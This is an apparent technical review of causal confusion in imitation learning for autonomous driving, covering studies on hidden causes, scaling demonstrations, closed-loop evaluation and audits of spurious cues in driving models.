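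DAgger, an older algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches, collects its data in much the same way. Its original purpose was to correct drift, and it adds little if the learner can already predict the expert exactly. But when a cause is hidden from the learner, the expert's labels are necessary no matter how much data there is or how capable the model is.

Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved when the learner has only recordings. If the learner picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the learner's action may have had a different hidden cause. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. They expect little harm when the observations make the hidden cause obvious, and more when the cause remains unclear, as it can in text whose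 writers left out their reasons.

### When memory is enough

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner with memory can match the expert's average reward in the long run if the hidden cause stays the same throughout an episode, the learner's observations eventually identify it, and early mistakes are recoverable. The training must also include the learner's own behaviour, with either an expert who answers queries or an environment in which the learner can practise. Cloning from recordings has no such guarantee, since a mistake at the start can affect the whole episode.

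The experiments tested the five-armed problem at many noise levels, with 2,000 pulls per episode. Training on the learner's own behaviour worked whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning matched the expert at some noise levels, but at slightly different ones it could keep pulling the first arm it tried, which is the right one a fifth of the time.

Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because a careless expert's choices reveal less about the hidden cause. In the slot-machine example, a clone can recover from a bad first guess if the expert pulls the best arm less than three times as often as each other arm, or less than about 43% of the time. A payout is then stronger evidence of which arm is best than a pull is.

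The same pattern appeared in a simulated running task. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloning performed worse when the learner could see its last five steps, but DAgger's performance did not drop sharply.

Vuorio and colleagues developed a method that does not require querying the expert. The learner first explores the environment by itself. It does not know the hidden cause, so its actions provide no evidence about that cause, and a second network learns to infer the cause only from the effects of those actions. That network then estimates the hidden cause in each expert recording, and the policy learns to imitate the expert given this estimate. In three simulated control tasks, the method clearly beat plain cloning, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third.

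They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, which partly answers the problem that Ortega and colleagues left open. The proof requires infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and in each one the expert must try every action in every situation infinitely often. A learner could then count, within each recording, how often each action led to each result, and so separate the effects of actions from the expert's reasons for choosing them. Plain cloning does not make this separation, so it would fail even on such data. Real data do not meet these conditions, because experts avoid most bad actions and recordings are finite.

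Memory helps less when the hidden cause keeps changing. Swamy and colleagues note that if each new value affects the learner's observations for only one step, the learner cannot refine its estimate over time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* studies hidden variables that change during an episode and that even the expert only partly knows.

Asking the expert can also fail. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, built a grid world in which a teacher policy knows which of four corners is the target and the student does not. The student can reach the target every time by searching, and a student trained by trial and error did so. But the teacher always goes straight to the right corner, even when DAgger queries it, so it never shows the student how to search. As a result, cloning the teacher gave a 24% success rate, and DAgger only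 38%.

### Unlimited demonstrations from a simulator

This problem also occurs at large scale in driving research. In the driving simulator CARLA, an expert program can produce as many demonstrations as researchers want. The program reads the exact state of the simulated world, but the student has to copy its driving from sensor data. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that students of a strong expert program drove far worse than the expert. On routes of about 2 km, the student scored 22.5 and the expert 73. The score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

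They identify three differences between expert and student:

- Visibility. The expert brakes for cars and pedestrians that are hidden from the student's sensors.
- Uncertainty. The expert knows the exact speed and acceleration of every other vehicle, so it can pass with very small safety margins.
- Intent. The expert follows a detailed route, while the student receives only the coordinates of the next target point.

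To reduce the first two, they rewrote the expert. The new version ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and brakes near visible hazards without relying on a precise forecast of their motion. It scores about the same as the old one, so any gain for the student doesn't come from a better driver. They then changed how the student receives its route. Every version in this table learned from the same amount of data:

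| | Long routes (Longest6 v2) | Short routes (Bench2Drive) |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Expert with less privileged information | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Target point combined earlier with the sensor data | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| Three target points in place of one | 42.13 | 89.29 |

The last two changes deal with a spurious cue, the next target point. The expert's recorded path nearly always leads towards this point, so a student can predict the path well by steering at it. When driving, students steered at the point even when that meant crossing a lane with traffic, or when the point lay inside an obstacle. Earlier work attributed this bias to a poor representation of the scene, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted when the representation was strong. They attribute it to the missing route information and to a small component, late in the network, that gave the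 target point too much weight. Weakening the bias made the car leave its route more often, because steering at the point had also brought it back after errors.

The best student scored 95 on the short routes, against 86.8 for the best earlier published method and 96.8 for the expert. Matching the student to the expert doesn't account for all of the gain over the earlier method, since the best student also had a larger network, more sensors and 73 hours of more varied driving instead of 40. Comparing sensors on the same smaller network is more informative. Adding lidar and radar to the cameras raised the score from 91.6 to 95.0 on short routes and from 43 to 54 on long ones.

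Extra sensors can solve the problem of a hidden cause by making it visible to the student. Radar, for example, measures other cars' speed, which the expert had read directly from the simulator. More hours of demonstrations from the original expert would only add scenes in which it brakes for something the student cannot detect, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this by varying the hours alone. When Mammadov and colleagues changed only what the students could see, giving them the teacher's observations, all the imitation methods they compared, including plain cloning, matched the teacher or came close.

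Nguyen and colleagues' best student still completed only 86.8% of the short routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. They attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and the student's inability to recover after leaving the route, which are limits of cloning that better sensors don't remove.

### Limiting what the expert knows

When better sensors aren't available for the student, the teacher's information can be restricted instead. Mammadov and colleagues train the teacher from the start on a representation that keeps only what teacher and student both observe. In the grid world, this representation predicted the target corner no better than chance, so the teacher had to learn to search, and the student then succeeded every time.

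Human demonstrators can work under similar restrictions. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people operate a robot that fits pegs into holes, and masked the shape of the hole on the operator's screen. The recordings kept the full image, so the policy received more visual information than the person it copied. The operators had to find the fit by trial and error, and policies that copied them did better on new shapes than policies that copied fully informed operators. The same held in two maze games where players saw only their immediate surroundings.

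Demonstrating a greater variety of tasks helps here. In Zisselman and colleagues' bound on the error in new tasks, one term grows with √(I/m), where I is how much information the demonstrator has about the particular task and m is the number of different tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m. A separate term accounts for how much worse the demonstrator performs for lack of information. That term can be zero when all that matters is getting the peg in eventually, but a driver who had to discover icy roads by trial and error would give poor demonstrations.

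## Does driving improve in step with the number of demonstrations?

Driving is a good test of whether more demonstrations help because it produces so many of them. One research group used 100 hours of simulated driving in 2019, and Waymo used 447,000 hours of real driving in 2025. Open-loop error kept falling as researchers added data, but closed-loop driving often stopped improving much earlier, and in one experiment it got worse.

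### The inertia problem from 2 to 100 hours

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the simulator CARLA, with four random seeds for each amount. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". In each test, it had to reach a destination within a time limit and without a collision.

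In "Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving", ten hours of demonstrations gave the best results in most conditions, most clearly in dense traffic and in surroundings absent from the training data. The most common failure attributed to biased data was the inertia problem, in which the policy treats the car's low speed as a cue to stay stopped. The speed reading can't simply be removed, because the policy needs it to decide whether to accelerate or brake. An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such episodes rose with the amount of training data.

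Their figures for 10 and 100 hours show where the extra data did harm:

| | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads, training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Empty roads, new town, training weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| Empty roads, new town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |
| Regular traffic, training town and weather | 83% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
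| Regular traffic, new town and new weather | 57% | 43% | 6% | 28% |

On empty roads in the new town and weather, crashes fell from 5% to 3% of episodes, so the entire 35-point drop in success came from cars that ran out of time. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because Codevilla and colleagues estimated that success on empty roads varied by about 4% between pretrained networks that differed only in random seed. In dense traffic, their estimate was 38%, so small differences there mean little.

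The extra 90 hours did harm only in some conditions. They made little difference in the training town and helped slightly in the new town under familiar weather. Their effect on running red lights also depended on the conditions. The share of lights that the policy crossed on red fell from 47% to 27% in the training conditions but rose from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather.

In the pedestrian example, more frames of the same kind did not change the balance between the cue and the cause, which would predict a constant rate of inertia failures, not a rising one. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that as a driving dataset grows, its variety increases more slowly than the number of examples of a few simple behaviours, so those behaviours come to dominate training. In Marty and colleagues' experiment with watermarked digits, networks relied more on features that were useless elsewhere once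 they had enough data to learn them, which may also explain the rise. Nobody has tested either explanation on these policies.

The dataset was unusually uniform. All of it came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of roads, in four kinds of weather, so 100 hours of driving must have covered each stretch hundreds of times. The expert was a program that read the exact state of the simulator, and Nguyen and colleagues later measured the drawbacks of this arrangement. The program drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns, and it never changed lanes or overtook. Increasing the number of hours fifty-fold added hardly any new kinds of driving, so the experiment tests only the effect of volume.

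The result also depended on pretraining. The networks in the table had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Without that step, networks did best with 100 hours of demonstrations, but their success rates were still lower than those pretrained networks achieved with less data. Inertia failures still became more common as the data grew, so causal confusion can get worse even while the overall success rate rises.

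A drop in success doesn't prove causal confusion either. Park and Levine found that a larger dataset could produce a worse policy in simulated robot tasks, and they count this experiment among the early reports of that effect. They also found that overfitting sometimes helps. A policy that has memorised its demonstrations can stay close to the nearest recorded motion, which may keep it out of unfamiliar situations. The count of stationary cars is therefore better evidence of reliance on a spurious cue than the drop in success.

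### Better prediction without better driving

Car fleets can supply recordings from thousands of roads, which removes the most obvious weakness of the CARLA experiment. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used the chipmaker NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. They doubled the training set nine times, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and kept the mix of road types, speeds and daylight the same. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used sets of 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, the largest totalling about 30,000 hours.

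In open-loop evaluation, both groups found that more data helped all the way. Zheng and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the error falls by the same percentage each time the data doubles:

Error ∝ N^(−0.188)

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations reduces the error by about 12%, so increasing the number from 10,000 to 4 million reduces the error by about two thirds.

Naumann and colleagues' curve flattens. Their policy predicted the car's path for the next three seconds, and the last doubling lowered the error at the end of that path from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or less than 3%. The best fit was a power law with a floor:

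Error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

The error is scaled so that its value at 16 hours is about 1. At 8,192 hours it is about 0.58, and according to the fitted curve, even unlimited data would lower it by only another 7%. On the same curve, a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. These projections are probably too low, because the curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that took 8,192.

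The floor depends partly on the network. A network with a larger image encoder, which raised the total from 18 to 31 million parameters, reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours.

The closed-loop results were less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues tested their policies in a photorealistic simulator, in two highway scenes with little traffic, and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed near 1 km even with 32 times as much data. Neither using larger networks nor making the training images look more like the simulator's increased this distance.

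They attribute the plateau partly to distribution shift, as the car drifts into positions that the human drivers rarely recorded. This fits the task, because a car on a nearly empty highway has little to react to except its own position in the lane. They propose adding recovery manoeuvres or training the policy in closed loop. The plateau could also come from the simulator, because the policies learned from real images but drove on rendered ones.

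Causal confusion also remains possible. Naumann and colleagues withheld the car's past path because it can predict the future path so well that a network may learn to ignore the road. But the policy still received the current speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A car that is slowing down has usually been braking, so the acceleration reading provides much of the same information as the dashboard lamp in de Haan and colleagues' example. Naumann and colleagues didn't test whether the policy relied on this reading.

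Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes as three-dimensional models, let the policy drive in them, and scored it in five areas. Its scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The score for obeying traffic rules fluctuated but rose overall. The closed-loop results did not follow a power law.

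Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor rule-following partly to causal confusion. They argue that the training objective doesn't refer to rules, so the policy has to infer them from images and paths. But they didn't change any inputs to test whether the policy was following the wrong cue, and the irregular scores could have other causes. They also acknowledge that their open-loop and closed-loop tests used different sets of scenes, so the difference in scenes may explain part of the gap between the results.

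### A few thousand of the right demonstrations

Because the closed-loop results were uneven, Zheng and colleagues changed the mix of demonstrations while keeping the total at 2 million. The policy did badly on two rare types of manoeuvre between main roads and side roads, so they included more examples of these.

| | Examples in training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| First manoeuvre | 4,972 | 0.788 |
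| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Second manoeuvre | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The paper describes the two steps as doubling and quadrupling the examples, but the increases were actually 45% and 339% for the first manoeuvre and 131% and 300% for the second. For the first manoeuvre, adding about 17,000 examples, less than 1% of the dataset, cut the error by a third. According to the paper's power law, cutting the average error by a third would take about eight times as much data of the usual mix.

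The overlap argument predicts this, because a rule such as "carry on as before" fails during rare manoeuvres. But the errors in the table are open-loop, and a lower error doesn't show that the policy had stopped using a spurious cue. It may only have learned a path it had rarely seen.

More demonstrations also helped the policy generalise somewhat. Zheng and colleagues left two types of situation out of the training data. The policy's open-loop error on those types was high with 50,000 demonstrations of other situations, but with 2 million it came close to the error on similar types that the policy had seen. One of the missing types was passing an obstacle on a highway, and the researchers think the policy combined what it had learned about driving fast with what it had learned about passing obstacles slowly.

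### When the network receives objects in place of images

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, found that closed-loop failures fell as a power law in the computing power used for pretraining. They had 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 15 times Li Auto's total and 55 times NVIDIA's.

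Their policy receives a list of objects that a separate perception system has extracted from the sensor data, rather than images. The list gives each road user's position, heading, speed and size over the past five seconds. The policy also receives the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It predicts how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, and it gives a probability for each possible movement, so the researchers can sample many different futures.

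For each of seven computing budgets, they trained networks of different sizes and looked for the combination of network size and data that gave the lowest error. The best size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where *C* is the budget. With ten times the computing budget, the best network was therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as much data. Because the data and the network grew together, the experiment does not show what more recordings would do for a network of fixed size.

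For the closed-loop tests, they briefly trained each network to follow a given route and then let it drive for 30 seconds at a time, among road users that either replayed a recording or reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the policy drew 128 possible plans and chose the one with the lowest value of

(average distance from the other plans) − α × (progress beyond the average plan)

The first part favours a typical plan, and the second favours one that gets further along the route. α sets how assertively the car drives. The researchers tuned α separately for each network until the ratio of scenes with too much progress to scenes with too little was about the same for all of them. Otherwise, a network might have seemed safer only because it drove more timidly.

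A scene counted as a failure if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had, or if it caused a collision. Failures fell steadily as pretraining compute increased, in line with the open-loop error. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of compute budgets is too narrow to establish that driving follows a power law. The fitted curve also has a floor, which they suspect comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the small set of object features. If a human driver reacts to something those features leave out, such as a pedestrian's glance, more recordings won't supply it.

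A policy that receives a list of objects doesn't always keep improving with more demonstrations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also gave a cloned policy a list of objects, and trained it on 100 to 80,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Each scene lasts nine seconds and has several cars to learn from, so the largest set covers 200 hours of traffic. As the training set grew to 10,000 scenes, the share of new scenes in which the car left the road fell from 35% to 7%, and it stayed there with more data. The share with collisions with other vehicles fell from 18% to 7% and then also stopped falling. The car reached its goal in about 71% of new scenes after training on 20,000 scenes and in 59% after training on 80,000, although results varied a good deal between seeds.

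### What could explain the disagreement?

| | Inputs | What grew | Closed-loop test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | One camera, speed, command | 2 to 100 hours | CARLA, which also supplied the training data | Destinations reached without a crash | Usually best at 10 hours |
| Naumann and colleagues | Front camera, speed, acceleration, jerk, planned manoeuvre | 16 to 8,192 hours, with two sizes of image encoder | Two rendered highway scenes | Distance before leaving the road | No gain after 256 hours |
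| Zheng and colleagues | Seven cameras, lidar, two seconds of history, route, traffic lights | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations | 3D models of recorded scenes | Five scores | Steady gains in two, slowing or unstable in three |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Objects, road shape, traffic lights, five seconds of history | Data and network together | Recorded and reactive road users | Scenes with wrong progress or a collision | Steady fall in failures |
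| Jeon and colleagues | Objects, road shape, five time steps | 100 to 80,000 scenes, one network size | Recorded scenes in a fast simulator | Goals, collisions, leaving the road | Little gain after 10,000 to 20,000 scenes |

Perception is the most obvious difference. A policy that receives a list of objects doesn't have to learn what a pedestrian looks like, and rendered images can't confuse it. In the pedestrian example, a better camera was enough to end the policy's reliance on the lamp. Waymo's perception system may have had a similar effect, even though five seconds of history gave the policy plenty of opportunity to copy the past. But Jeon and colleagues' policy had the same kind of input and still stopped improving, so good perception can't be the whole explanation.

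The size of the network may matter more. Baniodeh and colleagues' networks ranged from 0.9 to 118 million parameters, while Jeon and colleagues kept theirs at 1.4 million. A network that small might run out of capacity after 20,000 scenes. But Jeon and colleagues also trained a 1.2-million-parameter network by trial and error in the simulator, and after training on 10,000 scenes, it reached its goal in 99% of new ones. This shows that a network of about that size can drive well in this simulator, but not that it could learn to do so from recordings.

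There is better evidence that the form of the output matters. Naumann and colleagues' policy outputs a single path, which tends towards an average when human drivers do different things in similar situations. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared a single-path planner with a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a plan and so can produce different plans for the same scene. With little data, the single-path planner drove slightly better. After about 8,000 training scenes, its closed-loop gains slowed, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset.

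Waymo's policy also represents many possible futures, which fits this result. Jeon and colleagues' policy is a partial exception. It outputs a mixture of six distributions over the next action, yet its performance still levelled off as demonstrations were added. However, it predicts only one action at a time and does not compare whole plans.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Two of the three kinds of failure in Baniodeh and colleagues' Waymo study concern how far the car gets, and the steady improvements in Zheng and colleagues' study were in navigation and efficiency. These results are closer than "power law" and "no power law" suggest. Baniodeh and colleagues report one total for all failures, so a slower decline in collisions would not be visible.

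Tuning assertiveness can hide some causal confusion. Suppose a network has the inertia problem, and most of its 128 plans at a green light keep the car where it is. The typical plan is then to stay, but a large enough α makes the car choose one of the few plans that move off. A network that tends to stand still will receive a larger α, because tuning brings its ratio of too much progress to too little into line with the other networks' ratios. This adjustment is sensible for comparing networks, and a real car could use it too. But it corrects part of the inertia problem before the measurement, so the fall in failures doesn't show that larger networks with more data rely less on the car's own speed. Tuning can't remove the problem altogether, since a high α may also make the same car move when it should wait.

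Baniodeh and colleagues emphasise that they changed only the scale of a single design, whereas many earlier comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop results used policies of different designs. That is a fair objection to those comparisons, but it doesn't apply to Naumann and colleagues, who also kept one design within each series and found a plateau.

### Giving the network more to predict

A recorded action contains far less information than the image paired with it, so a network can often predict the action correctly while ignoring most of the scene. One way to prevent this is to train the network to predict something else as well.

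To reduce the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues had the image part of their network estimate the car's speed from the picture, so that it would learn to detect free road, bends and traffic lights and the policy would depend less on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

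In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output actions. These models usually start from a network pretrained on images and text. The researchers trained them on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames of driving. One version learned only to predict the human driver's path, and the other also learned to predict camera images. They tested two designs, one that turns images into a sequence of discrete codes and one that keeps them as continuous features.

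| Average path error in metres | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete codes, path only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Discrete codes, path and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous features, path only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous features, path and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the discrete design, the last hundredfold increase in data lowered the error by only 4% when the model predicted the path alone, and by 34% when it also predicted images. At 70 million frames, the path-only version, with about 8 billion parameters, was less accurate than a conventional driving network with 50 million parameters.

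Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images helps more as the amount of data grows. The results for the continuous design support this less clearly. In that design, the last increase in data reduced the path error by 21% with image prediction and 22% without it, but it reduced the collision rate by 41% with image prediction and only 22% without it.

Another comparison shows that extra data can do harm when models learn to predict only actions. Models were trained first on nuPlan, a large driving dataset, and then on NAVSIM, a smaller dataset with similar scenes but more difficult manoeuvres. The extra training on nuPlan often worsened models that predicted only the car's path, apparently because they had learned nuPlan's typical actions too thoroughly. It improved models that also predicted images.

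They also found that the best way to produce the path depends on the amount of data. On the roughly 100,000 frames of NAVSIM, a component that output one path directly did best. On the 70 million frames, a component that built the path step by step from probabilities had about a third fewer collisions than the direct one and an error of 1.01 metres, compared with 1.12. This is consistent with the advantage that diffusion planners have on large datasets.

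None of these results comes from closed-loop driving, since even the collision rate is calculated by checking the planned path against the recorded scene. The models also receive past actions as input, and predicting images does not stop a policy from copying those actions. Image prediction encourages the network to represent the pedestrian, but the policy may still base its braking on its last action.

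### Did reliance on spurious cues fall?

Jeon and colleagues looked for a change of this kind inside their cloned policy. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe predicts a nearby car's position one second ahead more accurately than a probe given only the raw input, the network has computed something about that car's motion.

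This advantage grew until about 10,000 scenes and then stopped growing, much as driving performance did. With more data, the policy attended less to distant vehicles, but it did not learn to single out nearby vehicles that were getting closer. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid most crashes.

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. With all of them gone, the policy left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though it had less to avoid. They conclude that the policy partly relied, spuriously, on the presence of other cars, probably because nearly all the recordings contain several. The drop in performance became smaller as the training data grew.

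This experiment intervenes on a possible cue at several dataset sizes, and its result favours more data, but it doesn't identify what the policy was using. Other cars may have shown it where the road went, or an empty road may have been unfamiliar. Further trials altered the policy's internal prediction of where another car would go. Its plan changed appropriately in 28 of the 43 cases that called for a new plan, which indicates that it took other cars into account. It succeeded in 20 of 23 cases that required a change of route and 4 of 5 that required slowing down, but only 4 of 15 that required speeding up. A reluctance to speed up resembles the inertia problem, though nobody checked whether the car's own speed was responsible.

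Of these groups, only Codevilla and colleagues defined a particular causal confusion, counted the failures it caused and compared the counts across dataset sizes. Inertia failures increased with data, whereas the dependence that Jeon and colleagues found decreased. The two results are compatible if the added recordings supplied many counterexamples to the misleading correlation in Jeon's study but few in Codevilla's. Real traffic scenes contain different numbers of cars, so a larger sample includes more cases with few other cars present, but another hour in the same simulated town mostly adds similar waits at red lights.

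The fleet studies could have included a similar count. Naumann and colleagues tested highway driving, where a car seldom has to start from rest. Baniodeh and colleagues recorded cases in which the car covered much less distance than the human driver, which would include cars that never started moving, but published them only as part of the total.

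## Do today's largest driving models still respond to the wrong cues?

At least one does. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA with about 10 billion parameters, can detect a stopped obstacle in its lane and still plan a path into it, because its planned speed depends mostly on how fast the car has been going. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed this by changing the model's inputs. Most of the scaling studies could not have exposed the problem, because they counted errors without changing the policy's inputs.

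One test of Alpamayo used pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in one of them. Alpamayo generates several possible paths for each scene. With the obstacle present, 58% of the paths hit it at one set of sites and 65% at another. The model had encoded the obstacle, because a simple classifier reading its internal visual representation could tell scenes with an obstacle from scenes without one almost perfectly. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late to avoid a collision.

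Next they removed one input at a time from 120 clips of real driving. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. This alone is weak evidence of a fault, because any sound planner needs to know the car's speed. A car at 15 m/s will travel further in the next six seconds than one at 5 m/s, and on a clear road the cameras show little reason to slow down. The paired scenes are better evidence, because the model changed its plan too little between scenes that required different plans.

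The failure also occurred in closed loop, in a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. Cercola and colleagues made the car ahead either drive on or stop. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the stopped car in 13. It never hit the car ahead when that car drove on. The researchers then penalized paths that entered the obstacle, using its exact position and without changing the network's weights, and the collisions disappeared. So the model could produce a braking path, but its visual input had too little influence on which path it chose.

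Recordings of human drivers rarely show hard braking for stationary objects, because people seldom drive fast towards one and brake at the last moment. Cercola and colleagues found 273 moments in real recordings with a stationary object roughly ahead. Most were cars parked at the kerb that required no braking, and only 2.5% of the model's paths touched the objects. More hours of the same driving would leave cases that call for hard braking just as rare, though nobody has retrained Alpamayo on different amounts of data to test the effect.

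### Two ways to decide that a cue is spurious

Searching a whole street scene for things that wrongly influence a driving model's plan is harder than checking whether the model brakes for an obstacle in the lane. Everyone agrees that a driver should brake for the obstacle, but the wider search requires a rule for which influences are legitimate.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, take the rule from physics. Each road user gets a plausibility score between 0 and 1:

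plausibility = detection confidence × max(overlap with the car's path, urgency of a collision) × weight for the type of road user

They then delete one road user at a time from the planner's internal list and measure how far the planned path moves. If the path moves a lot and the road user's plausibility is low, they flag the dependency as spurious.

They first tried the method on 400 artificial scenes and a toy planner with planted spurious dependencies, such as braking for mailboxes. The method found 89% of the planted dependencies, and 95% of the objects it flagged were correct. A rival method, which looked for influences that varied with the weather, did far worse. The planner braked for mailboxes in sun, rain and darkness, so comparing conditions could not reveal that dependency. The labelled environments that Bica and colleagues used have the same limit, because a spurious cue that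 is equally reliable in all of them looks like a cause.

An audit of SparseDrive, a planner with 86 million parameters, used 81 frames of real images from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Deleting a plausible road user moved the plan 9.5 times as far, on average, as deleting an implausible one. But deleting the most influential implausible road user in each frame moved it by 0.048 on average, slightly more than the 0.046 for a typical plausible one.

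Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner's spurious reliance is occasionally severe, but the comparison exaggerates this. It sets the largest of about 40 values per frame against an average, and the largest would be high even if the values varied only by chance. A road user can also be informative without being in the way. For example, a queue in the next lane may show that the light ahead is red. When Guo and colleagues deleted all the flagged road users, the planner's average error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as proof that open-loop error barely reflects spurious reliance, but the error could also have risen slightly because some of the deleted road users were useful.

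Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, use statistics in place of physics. They run a trained planner over its training set, collect its internal descriptions of objects, map features and traffic, and sort them into 19 clusters that stand for typical contexts. A new planner then learns to subtract from each description the part that the context predicts. The aim is to estimate what a scene would make the driver do if context and scene were independent:

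P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ P(plan | scene, context) × P(context)

This works only if the clusters capture the real confounders, which is not guaranteed. Context can also be a good reason to act, as when drivers slow down at junctions.

Tang and colleagues tested their planner on nuScenes by giving it false readings of the car's speed and measuring its average path error in metres.

| Speed reading | Original planner | CausalVAD |
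|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 |

The new planner handles an absurd speed reading much better. But with a reading of zero, both planners' errors grew about ninefold, so the relative dependence on speed hardly changed. As with Alpamayo, some of that dependence is legitimate. In closed-loop CARLA tests, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 14% to 19%.

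Neither audit provides much evidence about fleet-scale training. The labelled part of nuScenes has 850 scenes, and Guo and colleagues' 81 frames contained only 64 road users that they rated clearly plausible. CausalVAD's improvement came from a change of method on the same recordings, so it isn't evidence for or against adding more recordings.

### Does a model that gives the right reason also steer by it?

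Many recent driving models can answer questions, so an easier test may be to ask them what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and sorts everything visible into three groups. If a car is driving through a green light, the light is an active cause, because without it the car would behave differently. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing is dormant, because they would matter if they stepped out. A car parked off to the side is a distractor. A typical question asks whether the driver would have acted differently if the parked car had not been there.

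A language model drafted the causal diagram of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. In a later check of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with three of the official answers.

Ten driving models averaged 48.3%, 18 points below the 66.5% average of three general vision-language models. The best driving model scored 69.3%, close to the best general model's 70.6%, so training on driving does not necessarily destroy this ability. Four driving models could be compared with a general model built on the same or a closely related network. They scored between 2 and 34 points lower than their general counterparts, and Alpamayo had the largest drop.

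Driving models also tended to treat distractors as causes. On average, they scored 6.8 points higher on questions about active causes than on questions about distractors, while the general models scored 6.5 points lower on active causes than on distractors. The driving models' result is more reliable, since eight of the ten had a gap of at least 9 points in that direction. The general models' result comes mostly from one of the three models.

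Some of these errors have nothing to do with causes, because answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong. Four driving models scored below the 46% or so expected from random guessing. Unreadable answers can push a score below chance, which lack of knowledge alone should not do. The driving model ORION got every multiple-choice question wrong, apparently because its answers were unreadable.

The larger problem is that the models' answers may have little to do with their steering. Across the 13 models, accuracy in answering the questions was almost unrelated to the error of the planned path. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo's written reasoning with five contradictory versions, including an order to brake at once and an order to turn left, and the planned path stayed the same. Cercola and colleagues found a similar result when they turned a stopped car sideways to the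 road. The share of Alpamayo's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

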